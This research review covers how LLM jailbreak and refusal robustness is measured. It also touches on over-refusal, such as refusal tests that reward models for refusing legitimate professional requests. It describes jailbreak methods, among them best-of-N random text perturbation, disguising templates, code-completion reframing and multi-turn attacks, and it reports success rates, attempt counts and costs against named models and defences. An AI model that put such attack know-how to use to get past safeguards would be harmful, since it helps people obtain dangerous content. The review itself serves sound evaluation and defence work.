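Many requests in security-related fields are dual-use, meaning the same answer could help with legitimate work or with an attack. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark for national security and public safety, points out that the abilities needed to develop a malicious chemical agent may also serve chemical protection or education. Whether a model should answer often depends on who is asking, which it usually can't verify. Anthropic, for example, sorts cyber requests into several categories of use, not just harmful and harmless.

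A refusal test normally needs one right answer for each request. If a disputed request is labeled harmful, a model is marked wrong for helping a real chemist, and the developer can raise the score by making the model less useful. Leaving out disputed requests, as the Safety Index does, also leaves out requests that an attacker could pass off as ordinary professional work. Franco's largest category, with about a fifth of the requests, includes medical, legal and financial advice, where people could reasonably disagree about many requests.

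Evaluators also disagree about these cases. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared different evaluators' results on the same models. Their results for over-refusal had a correlation of 0.990, where 1 is perfect agreement, but their results for harmful compliance in borderline answers had a correlation of only 0.356.

Some test requests are barely harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 requests from an earlier jailbreak study. That study reported that models answered between 31% and 52% of them without any jailbreak. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten requests under "political activities" would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were acceptable. The earlier study had concluded that attacks on political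 requests were especially successful against two OpenAI models, despite the company's ban. To a large extent, it had probably measured how willing the models were to answer acceptable questions.

### Test items that leak into training

Once a test set is public, its requests can end up in the data that developers use to train new models. A model may then learn to refuse those requests without getting much better at refusing others, so its refusal rate would improve more than its security.

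Leakage is common in AI testing. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied 20 general benchmarks. They found that some base models, which are not yet trained to be assistants, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that weren't in their input. Giving no credit for the leaked items changed the models' ranking. The study didn't cover refusal tests, but public ones are open to the same problem.

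Evidence from safety tests is suggestive but less direct. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models, classifiers that screen requests for another model. The most accurate one, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into its training data. However, the new prompts often presented harmful requests as research or corporate work, so they may have been harder. A tester would need new prompts as difficult as the old ones to separate the two explanations.

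The usual remedy is to keep test items private. Scale AI uses a private set alongside the public FORTRESS prompts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps all its items private and takes its attacks from public competitions in which people try to break models, so its prompts should be closer to what attackers send than prompts researchers write themselves. For chemical weapons, it gives a 5.7% chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

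A drawback of private items is that outsiders can't inspect them. Chouldechova and colleagues could find the question about dating apps only because the earlier study had published its requests.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft Research treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a tester has to specify what counts as success, the distribution of harmful goals the attacker draws from, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and knowledge. Together these make up a threat model.

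They then set out two requirements that together make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A medical researcher wouldn't call a new treatment better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one, however large the trial. The second, measurement validity, is that each test accurately measures the probability it is meant to measure.

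Anthropic's 94.67% for Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra can't be used to compare the models' safety, because the two tests use such different requests. Adding a confidence interval to each figure wouldn't solve this.

Even tests with identical requests can fail the second requirement. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each actually fail 50% of the time, and a judge that correctly scores 80% of each system's answers. Because the judge tends to make different mistakes on each system, it reports attack success rates of 46% and 60%. They recommend that researchers publish a judge's error rates for each model and each type of jailbreak.

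MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, sees a similar problem with attacks. Organisations use their own informal collections, so they test different things under the same name. MLCommons proposes classifying jailbreaks by how they work, choosing test attacks systematically from each class, and running tests both with and without the attack. The difference between the two results shows how much that type of attack weakens the model.

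Publishing separate results also lets readers decide how much weight to give each kind of request. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has separate evaluations for challenging prompts, static jailbreaks and jailbreaks over several turns. Readers who know that a model refuses 99.9% of plain requests and 86% of disguised ones can calculate the overall refusal rate for any mix of the two, but they couldn't work out those two rates from an overall rate of 98.5% alone.

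### What the average is good for

In the mixture example, casual users, who ask plainly and once, would face the 99.9% refusal rate, so the headline rate of 98.5% slightly understates how often the model refuses them. If a million people each sent one plain harmful request, about 1,000 would get an answer, while a 98.5% refusal rate would mean 15,000. To find the true number, a developer would need to sample each kind of request in proportion to how often users send it. The requests OpenAI took from real use for GPT-6 Astra were deliberately challenging, so they are better suited to finding weaknesses than to estimating how often ordinary users get harmful answers.

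The average is also good for detecting regressions, where a new version loses a protection that the old one had. The requests don't have to be realistic or in the right mix for this, as long as both the mix and the realism stay the same. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gives an example. SecureBio ran its benchmark of requests for help with evading screening on an early variant of the model, with OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off. The variant rarely refused, although earlier models had often refused in this configuration. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the benchmark. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the change.

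Testing both versions on the same requests makes small changes easier to detect, because the tester can consider only the requests whose verdict changed. Suppose refusals fall from 985 to 970 out of 1,000, with 17 requests newly answered and 2 newly refused. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided would occur in fewer than one in a thousand tests. This is the idea behind McNemar's test, which Young uses to compare guardrail models.

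An average can hide a regression if other results improve. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, while the success rate of persuasion on criminal and economic requests rose from 0.5% to 15.7%. A test set with enough child-safety requests and few criminal and economic ones would have shown an improvement.

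## How success grows with repeated attempts

Premise 3 of the argument is that an attacker asks once. The small Llama model that Nguyen and colleagues tested had no failures when asked once, but it complied with many of the same requests within 100 tries. Probability theory explains how both results can be true of one model, and why a refusal rate alone isn't enough to predict how fast an attacker's chances grow. The growth depends on how the failures are spread over the requests.

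### Many attempts at one request

Suppose one attempt at a particular request succeeds with probability p, the per-request success probability. It fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The attacker succeeds unless every attempt fails:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

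With p = 1.5%, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 14% after 10 attempts, 50% after 46, 78% after 100 and 95% after 200. For any small p, the attacker needs about 0.7/p attempts for a 50% chance and about 3/p for a 95% chance. If a developer cuts p tenfold, to 0.15%, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance rises from about 200 to about 2,000. That would stop most people typing by hand, but probably not someone who has automated the attempts.

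ASR@k, the share of harmful requests for which at least one of k attempts succeeds, is the average of this formula over all the requests in the test. Putting the average p into the formula once gives the right answer only if every request has the same p.

A tester who has made n attempts at a request, c of them successful, can estimate the chance of success for any k up to n:

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

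Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the formula gives the share of those choices that include at least one success. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, it gives 19% for k = 10. The formula can't be used for k larger than n, as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, so any figure for a larger k is a forecast.

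### Three models with the same refusal rate

Consider three imaginary models, each of which refuses 98.5% of harmful requests when asked once.

- The uniform model has p = 1.5% for every request.
- The mixed model has a different p for each request, following a Beta distribution with α = 0.1 and a mean of 1.5%.
- The all-or-nothing model always answers 1.5% of the requests and never answers the rest.

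The Beta distribution is a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), so β is about 6.57 here. A smaller α puts more of the values near zero. In the mixed model, about half of the requests have less than a one in 10,000 chance of success per attempt, while about 4% have a chance above 10%.

| Attempts per request | Uniform model | Mixed model | All-or-nothing model |
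|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 14% | 9% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 78% | 25% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 40% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 52% | 1.5% |

A single-attempt test can't distinguish these models, however many requests it contains. In the mixed model, the easy requests succeed within the first few dozen attempts, and the rest hardly ever succeed. To succeed on 95% of requests, an attacker needs 200 attempts per request against the uniform model and roughly 60 trillion against the mixed one, while no number of attempts is enough against the all-or-nothing model.

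The uniform and all-or-nothing models are the two extremes of the Beta family. With the mean held at 1.5%, a very large α gives all requests nearly the same chance of success per attempt, and an α near zero gives each request a chance close to either 0 or 1.

### The worst case for a given average

No model with an average p of 1.5% can do worse than the uniform one, as long as attempts are independent. To prove this, write f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k for the chance of success within k attempts. Its second derivative is

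f″(p) = −k(k − 1)(1 − p)^(k − 2)

This is never positive for p between 0 and 1, so the curve is concave: it bends downwards and never rises above any of its tangents. Take the tangent at the average, m:

f(p) ≤ f(m) + f′(m)(p − m)

Now average both sides over all the requests. The left side becomes ASR@k. On the right, p − m averages to zero, which leaves f(m). There is also a lower limit, because a concave curve that runs from f(0) = 0 to f(1) = 1 lies on or above the straight line between those points, so f(p) is at least p. Together:

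m ≤ ASR@k ≤ 1 − (1 − m)^k

The all-or-nothing model gives the lower limit on ASR@100, and the uniform model gives the upper limit. With a 98.5% refusal rate, ASR@100 could be anywhere from 1.5% to 78%.

The upper limit also implies a minimum average p. If half of the requests succeed within 100 attempts, as Nguyen and colleagues found with the StrongREJECT rubric, that minimum is about 0.7%. A model at that minimum would still have about a 71% chance of completing a single pass over 50 requests without a failure. The clean score on one attempt is therefore compatible with the 50% success rate within 100 attempts.

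The results so far assume an attacker who keeps trying the same request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also analyzes an attacker who draws a new request at random for every attempt. Each attempt then succeeds with the average probability, and the variation between requests no longer matters. An attacker who sends 100 randomly chosen requests has a 78% chance of at least one success against each of the three models, including the all-or-nothing one.

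Which calculation applies depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants to embarrass the developer can use any harmful answer, and so can draw from the whole list. If the goal is a particular piece of malicious software, only requests that would help with it are useful, and the model probably treats many of those alike, so the attacker's chances should fall between the two calculations.

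### When rankings reverse

Because the spread matters, a model with a higher refusal rate can be less secure against a persistent attacker. A fourth model, which always answers 5% of requests and never answers the rest, shows this. On one attempt, it refuses 95% of requests, while the uniform model refuses 98.5%. After four attempts, the attack success rate is already higher for the uniform model, and after ten it is 14% for the uniform model and still 5% for the fourth.

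Feng and colleagues found a reversal of this kind between two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. One attack makes random changes to the text of a request, and the other adds text written by a specially trained model. Based on the distributions they fitted, the added text works on about 27% of single attempts and the random changes on about 15%. By the 15th attempt, the random changes had the higher success rate. After 1,000 attempts, they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the added text.

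*Fair ASR* (2026) ranked eight attacks by their average success against five models. One attack came eighth when each attacker could send a single message, third with five messages and sixth with 100, but the strongest attack stayed first throughout. Nguyen and colleagues also found that two attacks swapped places when the number and arrangement of attempts changed.

These rankings compare attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to rankings of models. A developer who compares two models on one attempt each may pick the one that is easier to break with repeated attempts.

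### How exponential curves average to a power law

If each attempt at a single request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. This chance shrinks exponentially, falling by the same fraction with each further attempt. Averages over whole test sets often behave differently. Researchers who made thousands of attempts per request found that the share of requests for which every attempt had failed shrank roughly as a power law, k^(−b) for some constant b. Under a power law, the attacker has to multiply the number of attempts by the same factor for each equal proportional reduction in that share, so progress keeps slowing.

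Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference between the power law and the exponential curve that the formula predicts. They took existing records of repeated attacks on seven models, using 159 requests from the HarmBench test set, and plotted each request separately. The individual curves were exponential, and the power law appeared only in the average across requests.

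This happens because easier requests tend to succeed first. After k attempts, most requests with p well above 1/k have succeeded, and most with p well below 1/k have not. The share that has not yet succeeded is therefore close to the share with p below 1/k. In the mixed model, about half of the requests have p below one in 10,000, and 48% have still not succeeded after 10,000 attempts.

How fast the average falls therefore depends on how many requests have a tiny p. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b − 1). Under mild conditions, a power law in the average also implies a density of that shape. Strictly, the theorems concern the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which almost equals the share of requests that have not yet succeeded once that share is small. For a Beta distribution,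 b is α. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had already derived power-law decay from a Beta distribution for models that make repeated attempts at difficult tasks.

For one of the seven models, Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate rose faster than any power law. All 159 requests succeeded within the attempts made, so no group of nearly impossible requests slowed the rise in the average.

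The power law therefore depends partly on the test set, not only on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why benchmarks tend to produce it: benchmark designers deliberately include problems of varying difficulty, and researchers are more likely to be interested in data that show a neat pattern. If the first is right, an attacker whose requests are all about equally difficult would see their success rate grow faster with repeated attempts than the benchmark suggests.

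### Predicting many attempts from a few

Testing every request 1,000 or 10,000 times is expensive, so it would help to predict the result from a smaller test. SABER, a method Feng and colleagues published in January 2026, does this in three steps.

First, the tester makes a modest number of attempts, n, at each request and counts the successes. Second, the tester finds the values of α and β that make those counts most probable. The calculation treats each count as a noisy sign of the request's true p, so a request with no successes in 100 attempts doesn't automatically get p = 0. Third, the tester extrapolates to a larger number of attempts, N. If p follows a Beta distribution, the average of (1 − p)^N has an exact form:

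ASR@N = 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N, the second bracket is close to N^(−α), which gives the formula that SABER uses:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) · N^(−α)

In the mixed model, Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) is about 1.2. The approximation gives 24.4% at 100 attempts, compared with the exact 24.8%, and by 10,000 attempts the two are practically the same. It is inaccurate for small N: at 10 attempts it gives 5% instead of 9%, and at one attempt it gives an impossible negative rate. Feng and colleagues correct for this by replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which gives 9% at 10 attempts.

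The exponent α sets the speed. Ten times as many attempts multiply the share of requests still holding out by 10^(−α), which is 0.79 for α = 0.1 and 0.1 for α = 1. A small α means slow growth. (A remark in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its formulas are right.)

The version that worked best in most of the tests doesn't need β. It starts from the success rate measured at n attempts:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

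Suppose 60% of requests have not succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.3. After 1,000 attempts, about half of those should still not have succeeded, so the attack success rate would rise from 40% to 70%.

### How accurate the predictions were

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on all 12 combinations of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two judges, using the same 159 requests from HarmBench. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to establish the true rates, then had SABER predict ASR@1000 from only 100 of those attempts.

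SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The alternative of putting each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N was off by 12.04 points, because it predicts that any request without a success in the first 100 attempts will never succeed. For the random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate was 92.6% according to one judge. SABER predicted 89.4% and the alternative predicted 77.2%.

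SABER's largest error was about 6 points. Its estimates were too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in only two, so it usually understated the risk. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine combinations. For the others, Feng and colleagues point to weak test results or to too many requests that almost always or almost never succeeded.

The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. Based on 200 attempts per request, it predicted that one attack on the Llama model would need 466 attempts to succeed on 95% of requests, and the actual number was 484. Two other predictions were less accurate, at 382 attempts when the actual number was 320 and 197 when it was 223.

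These good results come from a fairly easy version of the problem. The predictions extrapolated only tenfold, from 100 attempts per request to 1,000. The true success rates at 1,000 attempts were all above 70%, so 100 attempts per request produced plenty of successes to estimate from. A model that rarely complied within 100 attempts would provide much less information about α. Feng and colleagues didn't test the frontier models of the time, because of the cost.

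Fitting a distribution seems better than the older method of drawing a straight line through the measured success rates on logarithmic axes and extending it. Kazdan and colleagues, who fitted a Beta distribution in much the same way a few months before SABER, list several faults in the older method. The points come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are noisier than others. A power law may also hold only at large k, in which case a line through the early points has the wrong slope. In their tests, such lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

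The two groups differ on how to divide a limited number of attempts among requests. Kazdan and colleagues concentrate attempts on the requests with the fewest successes so far, because the behaviour at large k depends almost entirely on requests with a tiny p. Feng and colleagues found that, with 10,000 attempts in total, about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests gave the most precise estimate of α. A tester can combine the two approaches by using many requests and giving extra attempts to the hard ones.

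### When growth becomes exponential

A power law needs requests that come arbitrarily close to being perfectly safe. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, published by Harvard's Kempner Institute in June, worked out what happens without them. For large k, under an assumption about the shape of the distribution near its safest end, they found:

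share still holding out ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

C and ν are constants that depend on how many requests lie near the safest end. The important number is μ, which is zero if some requests have a chance of a harmful answer arbitrarily close to zero. In that case, the power law remains. If even the safest requests have some minimum chance above zero, μ is positive and the exponential term eventually dominates.

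Even a small minimum chance of success per attempt greatly reduces the share of requests that hold out over thousands of attempts. If the chance is at least 0.1% for every request, at most 37% hold out after 1,000 attempts and 0.7% after 5,000. In the mixed model, which has no minimum, 48% hold out after 10,000. A test with 100 attempts per request would barely reveal the difference, because a 0.1% minimum only multiplies the share holding out by 0.9 over that range. If such a minimum exists, a power law fitted to the test results would greatly overestimate the share that holds out over thousands of attempts.

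Halder and colleagues found both kinds of growth in experiments. Without an attack, the success rate on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, grew slowly, in line with a power law. When they added adversarial text to the requests, it grew much faster, consistent with the exponential term. On a stronger model, which they label GPT-Turbo-4.5, growth stayed close to a power law even under attack. They suggest that growth becomes exponential when the attack is strong relative to the model's safety training, because every request then has some real chance of success.

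In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the change to exponential growth reveals little about the model. A test set has a limited number of requests, so one of them is the hardest. Once all the others have succeeded, the average follows that request's curve, which is exponential. Any finite test will therefore eventually show exponential growth if every request can succeed. Biroli demonstrated this with random subsets of 400 AdvBench requests, where the change appeared later in larger subsets. This would also account for the result on Llama 3 8B, where all 159 requests succeeded.

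Biroli also rejects a fixed power law. In attacks on a small Qwen model, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. He replaces the Beta distribution with one that has fewer nearly impossible requests. After fitting both distributions to at most 100 altered versions of each request, he used them to predict results for up to 10,000. For two Qwen models, predictions from his distribution of the share of requests with no successful attack were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta distribution.

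This is a harder test than Feng and colleagues' because it extrapolates 100 times beyond the data, and the Beta distribution did lose accuracy. But Biroli tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The main judge was also very unreliable. When people checked answers from one model, only 14% of those the judge had flagged were harmful. Biroli repeated the analysis with stricter judging and got the same ranking of methods, which makes the result more believable as a description of the curves, but the absolute success rates are a poor measure of real harm.

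Random false alarms by the judge can also make the measured growth exponential, because they give every request an apparent minimum chance of success and add up over repeated attempts. Halder and colleagues used Mistral-7B, a small model, as their judge. False alarms at a constant rate can't fully explain their result, because they measured slow growth with the same judge when they didn't use the attack. But an attack that makes answers less coherent could also raise the rate of false alarms.

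### What an extrapolation takes for granted

Every forecast of this kind depends on requests that the tester has never seen succeed. Suppose one request has no chance of succeeding and another has a 0.1% chance on each attempt. The second has a 90% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts, so a test of that size usually can't distinguish them. Over 10,000 attempts, the second will almost certainly succeed at least once.

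The basic version of SABER assumes that every request succeeds eventually. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which some share of requests, π, can never succeed, so the attack success rate levels off at 1 − π. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) needed such an extension for its data, because many requests never succeeded in 100 attempts while others succeeded almost every time. Early data hardly constrain π, although π determines where the curve levels off. Kazdan and colleagues note that even 10,000 attempts per request are too few to measure a per-attempt success probability p below about one in 10,000, and that frontier developers need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts.

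The fitted values are also specific to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests. Feng and colleagues warn that α and β may change if the requests change, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the same point about success curves in general. A developer can't use α measured with one attack to predict how well the model will resist another.

The calculations also assume that p stays the same from the first attempt to the last. Developers can break this assumption by closing accounts. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 5% chance of a permanent ban. An attacker who keeps trying against the uniform model until they succeed or are banned then has an overall chance of success of 0.015/(0.015 + 0.985 × 0.05), or about 23%. Without bans, it would approach 100%. An attacker who can easily open new accounts regains much of the advantage of repeated attempts.

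When attempts aren't independent, success can grow more slowly or more quickly than the formula predicts. It grows more slowly if an attacker sends near-copies of one message, because those attempts tend to fail together. When it grows more quickly, the uniform model is no longer the worst case. For example, suppose exactly one of 67 possible wordings works, so a wording picked at random succeeds 1.5% of the time. An attacker who picks at random each time has about a 50% chance of succeeding within 46 attempts. An attacker who never repeats a failed wording has a 69% chance by then and is certain to succeed by the 67th attempt.

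## Experiments with best-of-n jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) introduced the best-known test of repeated attacks. The attacker takes one harmful request, makes small random changes to its spelling and capitalisation, and sends it. If the model refuses, the attacker makes a fresh set of random changes to the original and tries again, up to N times. Because the attacker repeats the request without learning from refusals, the method tests premise 3 almost in isolation.

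### Results on the models of 2024

Hughes and colleagues used 159 plainly worded requests from HarmBench and allowed up to 10,000 attempts at each. GPT-4o judged the answers, and people then reviewed every answer it flagged. An answer counted as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if the information was incomplete.

When the researchers sent each request once, without changes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of them, which is one request in 159. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave none. On this test, the two models therefore had refusal rates of about 99.4% and 100%. Repeated attempts with random changes gave very different results:

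| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

The attack was cheap. Hughes and colleagues estimate that 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost about $9, including the judge. Small runs like this probably cost somewhat more than estimated, because the figures rise roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, even though a request needs no more attempts once one has succeeded. The most expensive run in the table, with 10,000 attempts per request on Gemini 1.5 Pro, still cost only about $3,400.

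The increase from 0.6% to 78% came from both repeating the request and varying it. To separate the two effects, the researchers also sent each request 500 times unchanged. With the same number of attempts, random changes made the success rate 3.5 to 22 times as high as repetition alone on three leading models. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, repetition alone succeeded on about 7% of requests and random changes on 24%. Repetition was therefore enough to spoil a perfect refusal rate, but most of the successes also needed variation.

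The figures for 10,000 attempts are probably slightly too low. The search on a request stopped when the judge flagged an answer. If a human reviewer later rejected that answer, the request usually counted as a failure, although more attempts might have succeeded. The figures for 100 attempts are more likely to be too high. Hughes and colleagues estimated them by shuffling the order of the recorded attempts, and most records ended at or soon after the first success. If a record ended with its first success on attempt 200, shuffling would put that success among the first 100 attempts half of the time, although the real search had found nothing by then.

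The judge's false alarms did not inflate these figures much, because people had read the answers behind every success.

The results also confirm that the chance of success varies greatly between requests, as the number of attempts needed often differed by several orders of magnitude. Requests that were hard on one model tended to be hard on the others too, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. An attacker's chances therefore depend heavily on what they request, and switching to another model doesn't necessarily make a hard request easy.

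### Forecasting 10,000 attempts from 1,000

Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the negative logarithm of the attack success rate:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between models. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks −log(ASR) by the same proportion for a given model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −log(ASR) fell 47%, from 0.887 at 100 attempts to 0.467 at 1,000. Another 47% fall would give 0.246 at 10,000 attempts, or a success rate of 78.2%, close to the measured rate of 78.0%.

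The researchers fitted the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the result at 10,000. Their predictions were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points for text, and 4.6 points across text, images and audio. The predictions tended to be too low for the models that were easiest to break, partly because the method assumed that a request that had not yet succeeded never would.

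Giving requests with no successes a small chance of success cut the forecast error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3.3 points to 0.9. But the same correction overestimated the success rate of image attacks on that model by 32 points. The forecast depended on a guess about the requests with no successes, and the later methods based on a Beta distribution have the same weakness. Schaeffer and colleagues add that the attempts were not strictly independent, because the researchers sent them in batches of 60 and stopped after a success, but they consider this a minor correction.

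### Models with extra defences

Two of the models in the study had defences beyond ordinary refusal training. One was a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. After 10,000 attempts, the attack had succeeded on 52% of requests, compared with 94% for Llama 3.1 8B without the defence. This is an improvement, but a model that gives harmful answers to about half the requests is not secure against someone who can make that many attempts.

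The other was Cygnet, a commercial model from Gray Swan that combines circuit breakers with undisclosed defences. The standard attack succeeded on 5% of requests within 6,000 attempts, but on 67% after the researchers changed the system prompt. In about 90% of the answers that the judge flagged, the defence activated, but only after the model had given some harmful information. Whether such an answer counts as a failure depends on how useful the partial information is to an attacker.

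The 5% and 67% also show how much a success rate depends on the particular attack, even with thousands of attempts. Combining random changes with a second jailbreak cut the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a factor of about 28. A limit on attempts that stops one attack may therefore be far too high to stop another.

Hughes and colleagues presented the work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 and added o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, to the systems the attack defeats.

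### Evidence from newer models

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the 89% for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are weak evidence of how well a current model would resist. There is less evidence on repeated sampling of current models, partly because many researchers test only models they can run themselves. Monteuuis and colleagues, for example, left out proprietary models because systematic jailbreak tests would probably violate the providers' terms of service.

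*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports a test that is fairly close to repeated sampling. Each of 7,826 requests was disguised with six fixed templates, for about 47,000 attempts on each model. Of these, 80 succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5. Even if every success was on a different request, at most 1.0% and 0.2% of requests succeeded within six attempts. Simple changes to the text seem to work much less well on these models than they did on models in 2024.

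However, six attempts are too few to show how many requests would succeed within 1,000. By the limits in the previous section, an average success rate of 0.17% per attempt could mean that anywhere from 0.17% to 82% of requests succeed within 1,000 independent attempts.

Anthropic has published success rates by number of attempts for prompt injection, an attack that works through text the model reads. VentureBeat reported the figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, prompt injection never succeeded in 200 attempts.

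If every attack scenario had the same 17.8% chance of success per attempt, eight independent attempts would have reached a 79% success rate. It actually took far more, which suggests that some scenarios were much harder than others. Still, more than three quarters of attacks eventually succeeded without the safeguards, and more than half with them. These rates can't be carried over to refusals by current models, because prompt injection is a different problem from harmful requests and Anthropic describes its later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark.

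Tests of longer conversations also show that single-attempt rates are a poor guide to how well a model resists a persistent attacker. In Cisco's tests, single-turn attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% on GPT-5.4, while multi-turn attacks succeeded 11.16% and 24.68% of the time. The two models look almost equally secure against single-turn attacks, but GPT-5.4 fails more than twice as often against multi-turn ones. The increase doesn't come from repetition alone, however, because an attacker in a conversation can respond to what the model writes.

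### When 100 attempts are really one

A count of attempts is meaningful only if the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports getting this wrong in its own experiments. The researchers stored 100 answers to each of 100 HarmBench requests and used the exact formula from the previous section to calculate the success rate for fewer attempts. The formula is arithmetically correct however the researchers produced the answers.

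In one arm of the study, the attack turned each request into a code-completion task with the same wording every time, and the researchers had switched off the model's randomness. The 100 answers therefore differed only because of small numerical variations in the computing, so they were in effect one attempt copied 100 times. The formula's result didn't describe what an attacker with 100 real attempts would achieve. The researchers switched the randomness back on and reran the whole experiment.

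As a check, they recommend counting the distinct answers to each request, taking the median over the requests, and dividing it by the number of attempts. After the repair, the result was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the main tests. A low value doesn't always mean an error, because a classifier that blocks every attempt may return the same refusal message each time.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even with randomness switched off. Monteuuis and colleagues sent harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at the setting that should make output deterministic. The answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An attacker who resends the same message may therefore get a new answer from one model but mostly the same answer from another.

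The design of the safeguards matters too. *Depth, Not Breadth* used the code-completion attack to compare two defences on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model. SAGE instructs the model to assess the request before answering, in the same response. LlamaGuard-3-8B is a separate classifier that screens the request beforehand.

| Defence | Individual attempts stopped | Requests that succeeded at least once in 100 attempts |
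|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 99.8% | 12 of 100 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 95.6% | 10 of 100 |

SAGE would look far better than LlamaGuard in a single-attempt test, since it lets through about one twentieth as many attempts. After 100 attempts, that advantage is gone. The difference between 12 and 10 is too small to show that SAGE is worse. Both numbers fit the limits in the previous section. With 0.2% of attempts succeeding, at most 18% of requests can succeed within 100 independent attempts, and SAGE came fairly close to that upper limit. LlamaGuard's upper limit was 99%, but its result was near the bottom of its range because its failures were concentrated on a few requests.

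This is probably because SAGE makes a new safety decision on every attempt, while a classifier gives the same verdict whenever it sees the same text. When the researchers switched off the model's randomness, the number of requests that got past SAGE fell from 12 to zero, while the number that got past LlamaGuard fell only from 10 to 9.

Against LlamaGuard on Llama-3.1-8B, repeatedly sending one fixed disguised text succeeded on 13 of 100 requests, but rewording the request before disguising it succeeded on 57. The same change raised successes against SAGE from 67 to 74, which could be chance. An attempt is therefore new only if it varies something that affects the defence's decision.

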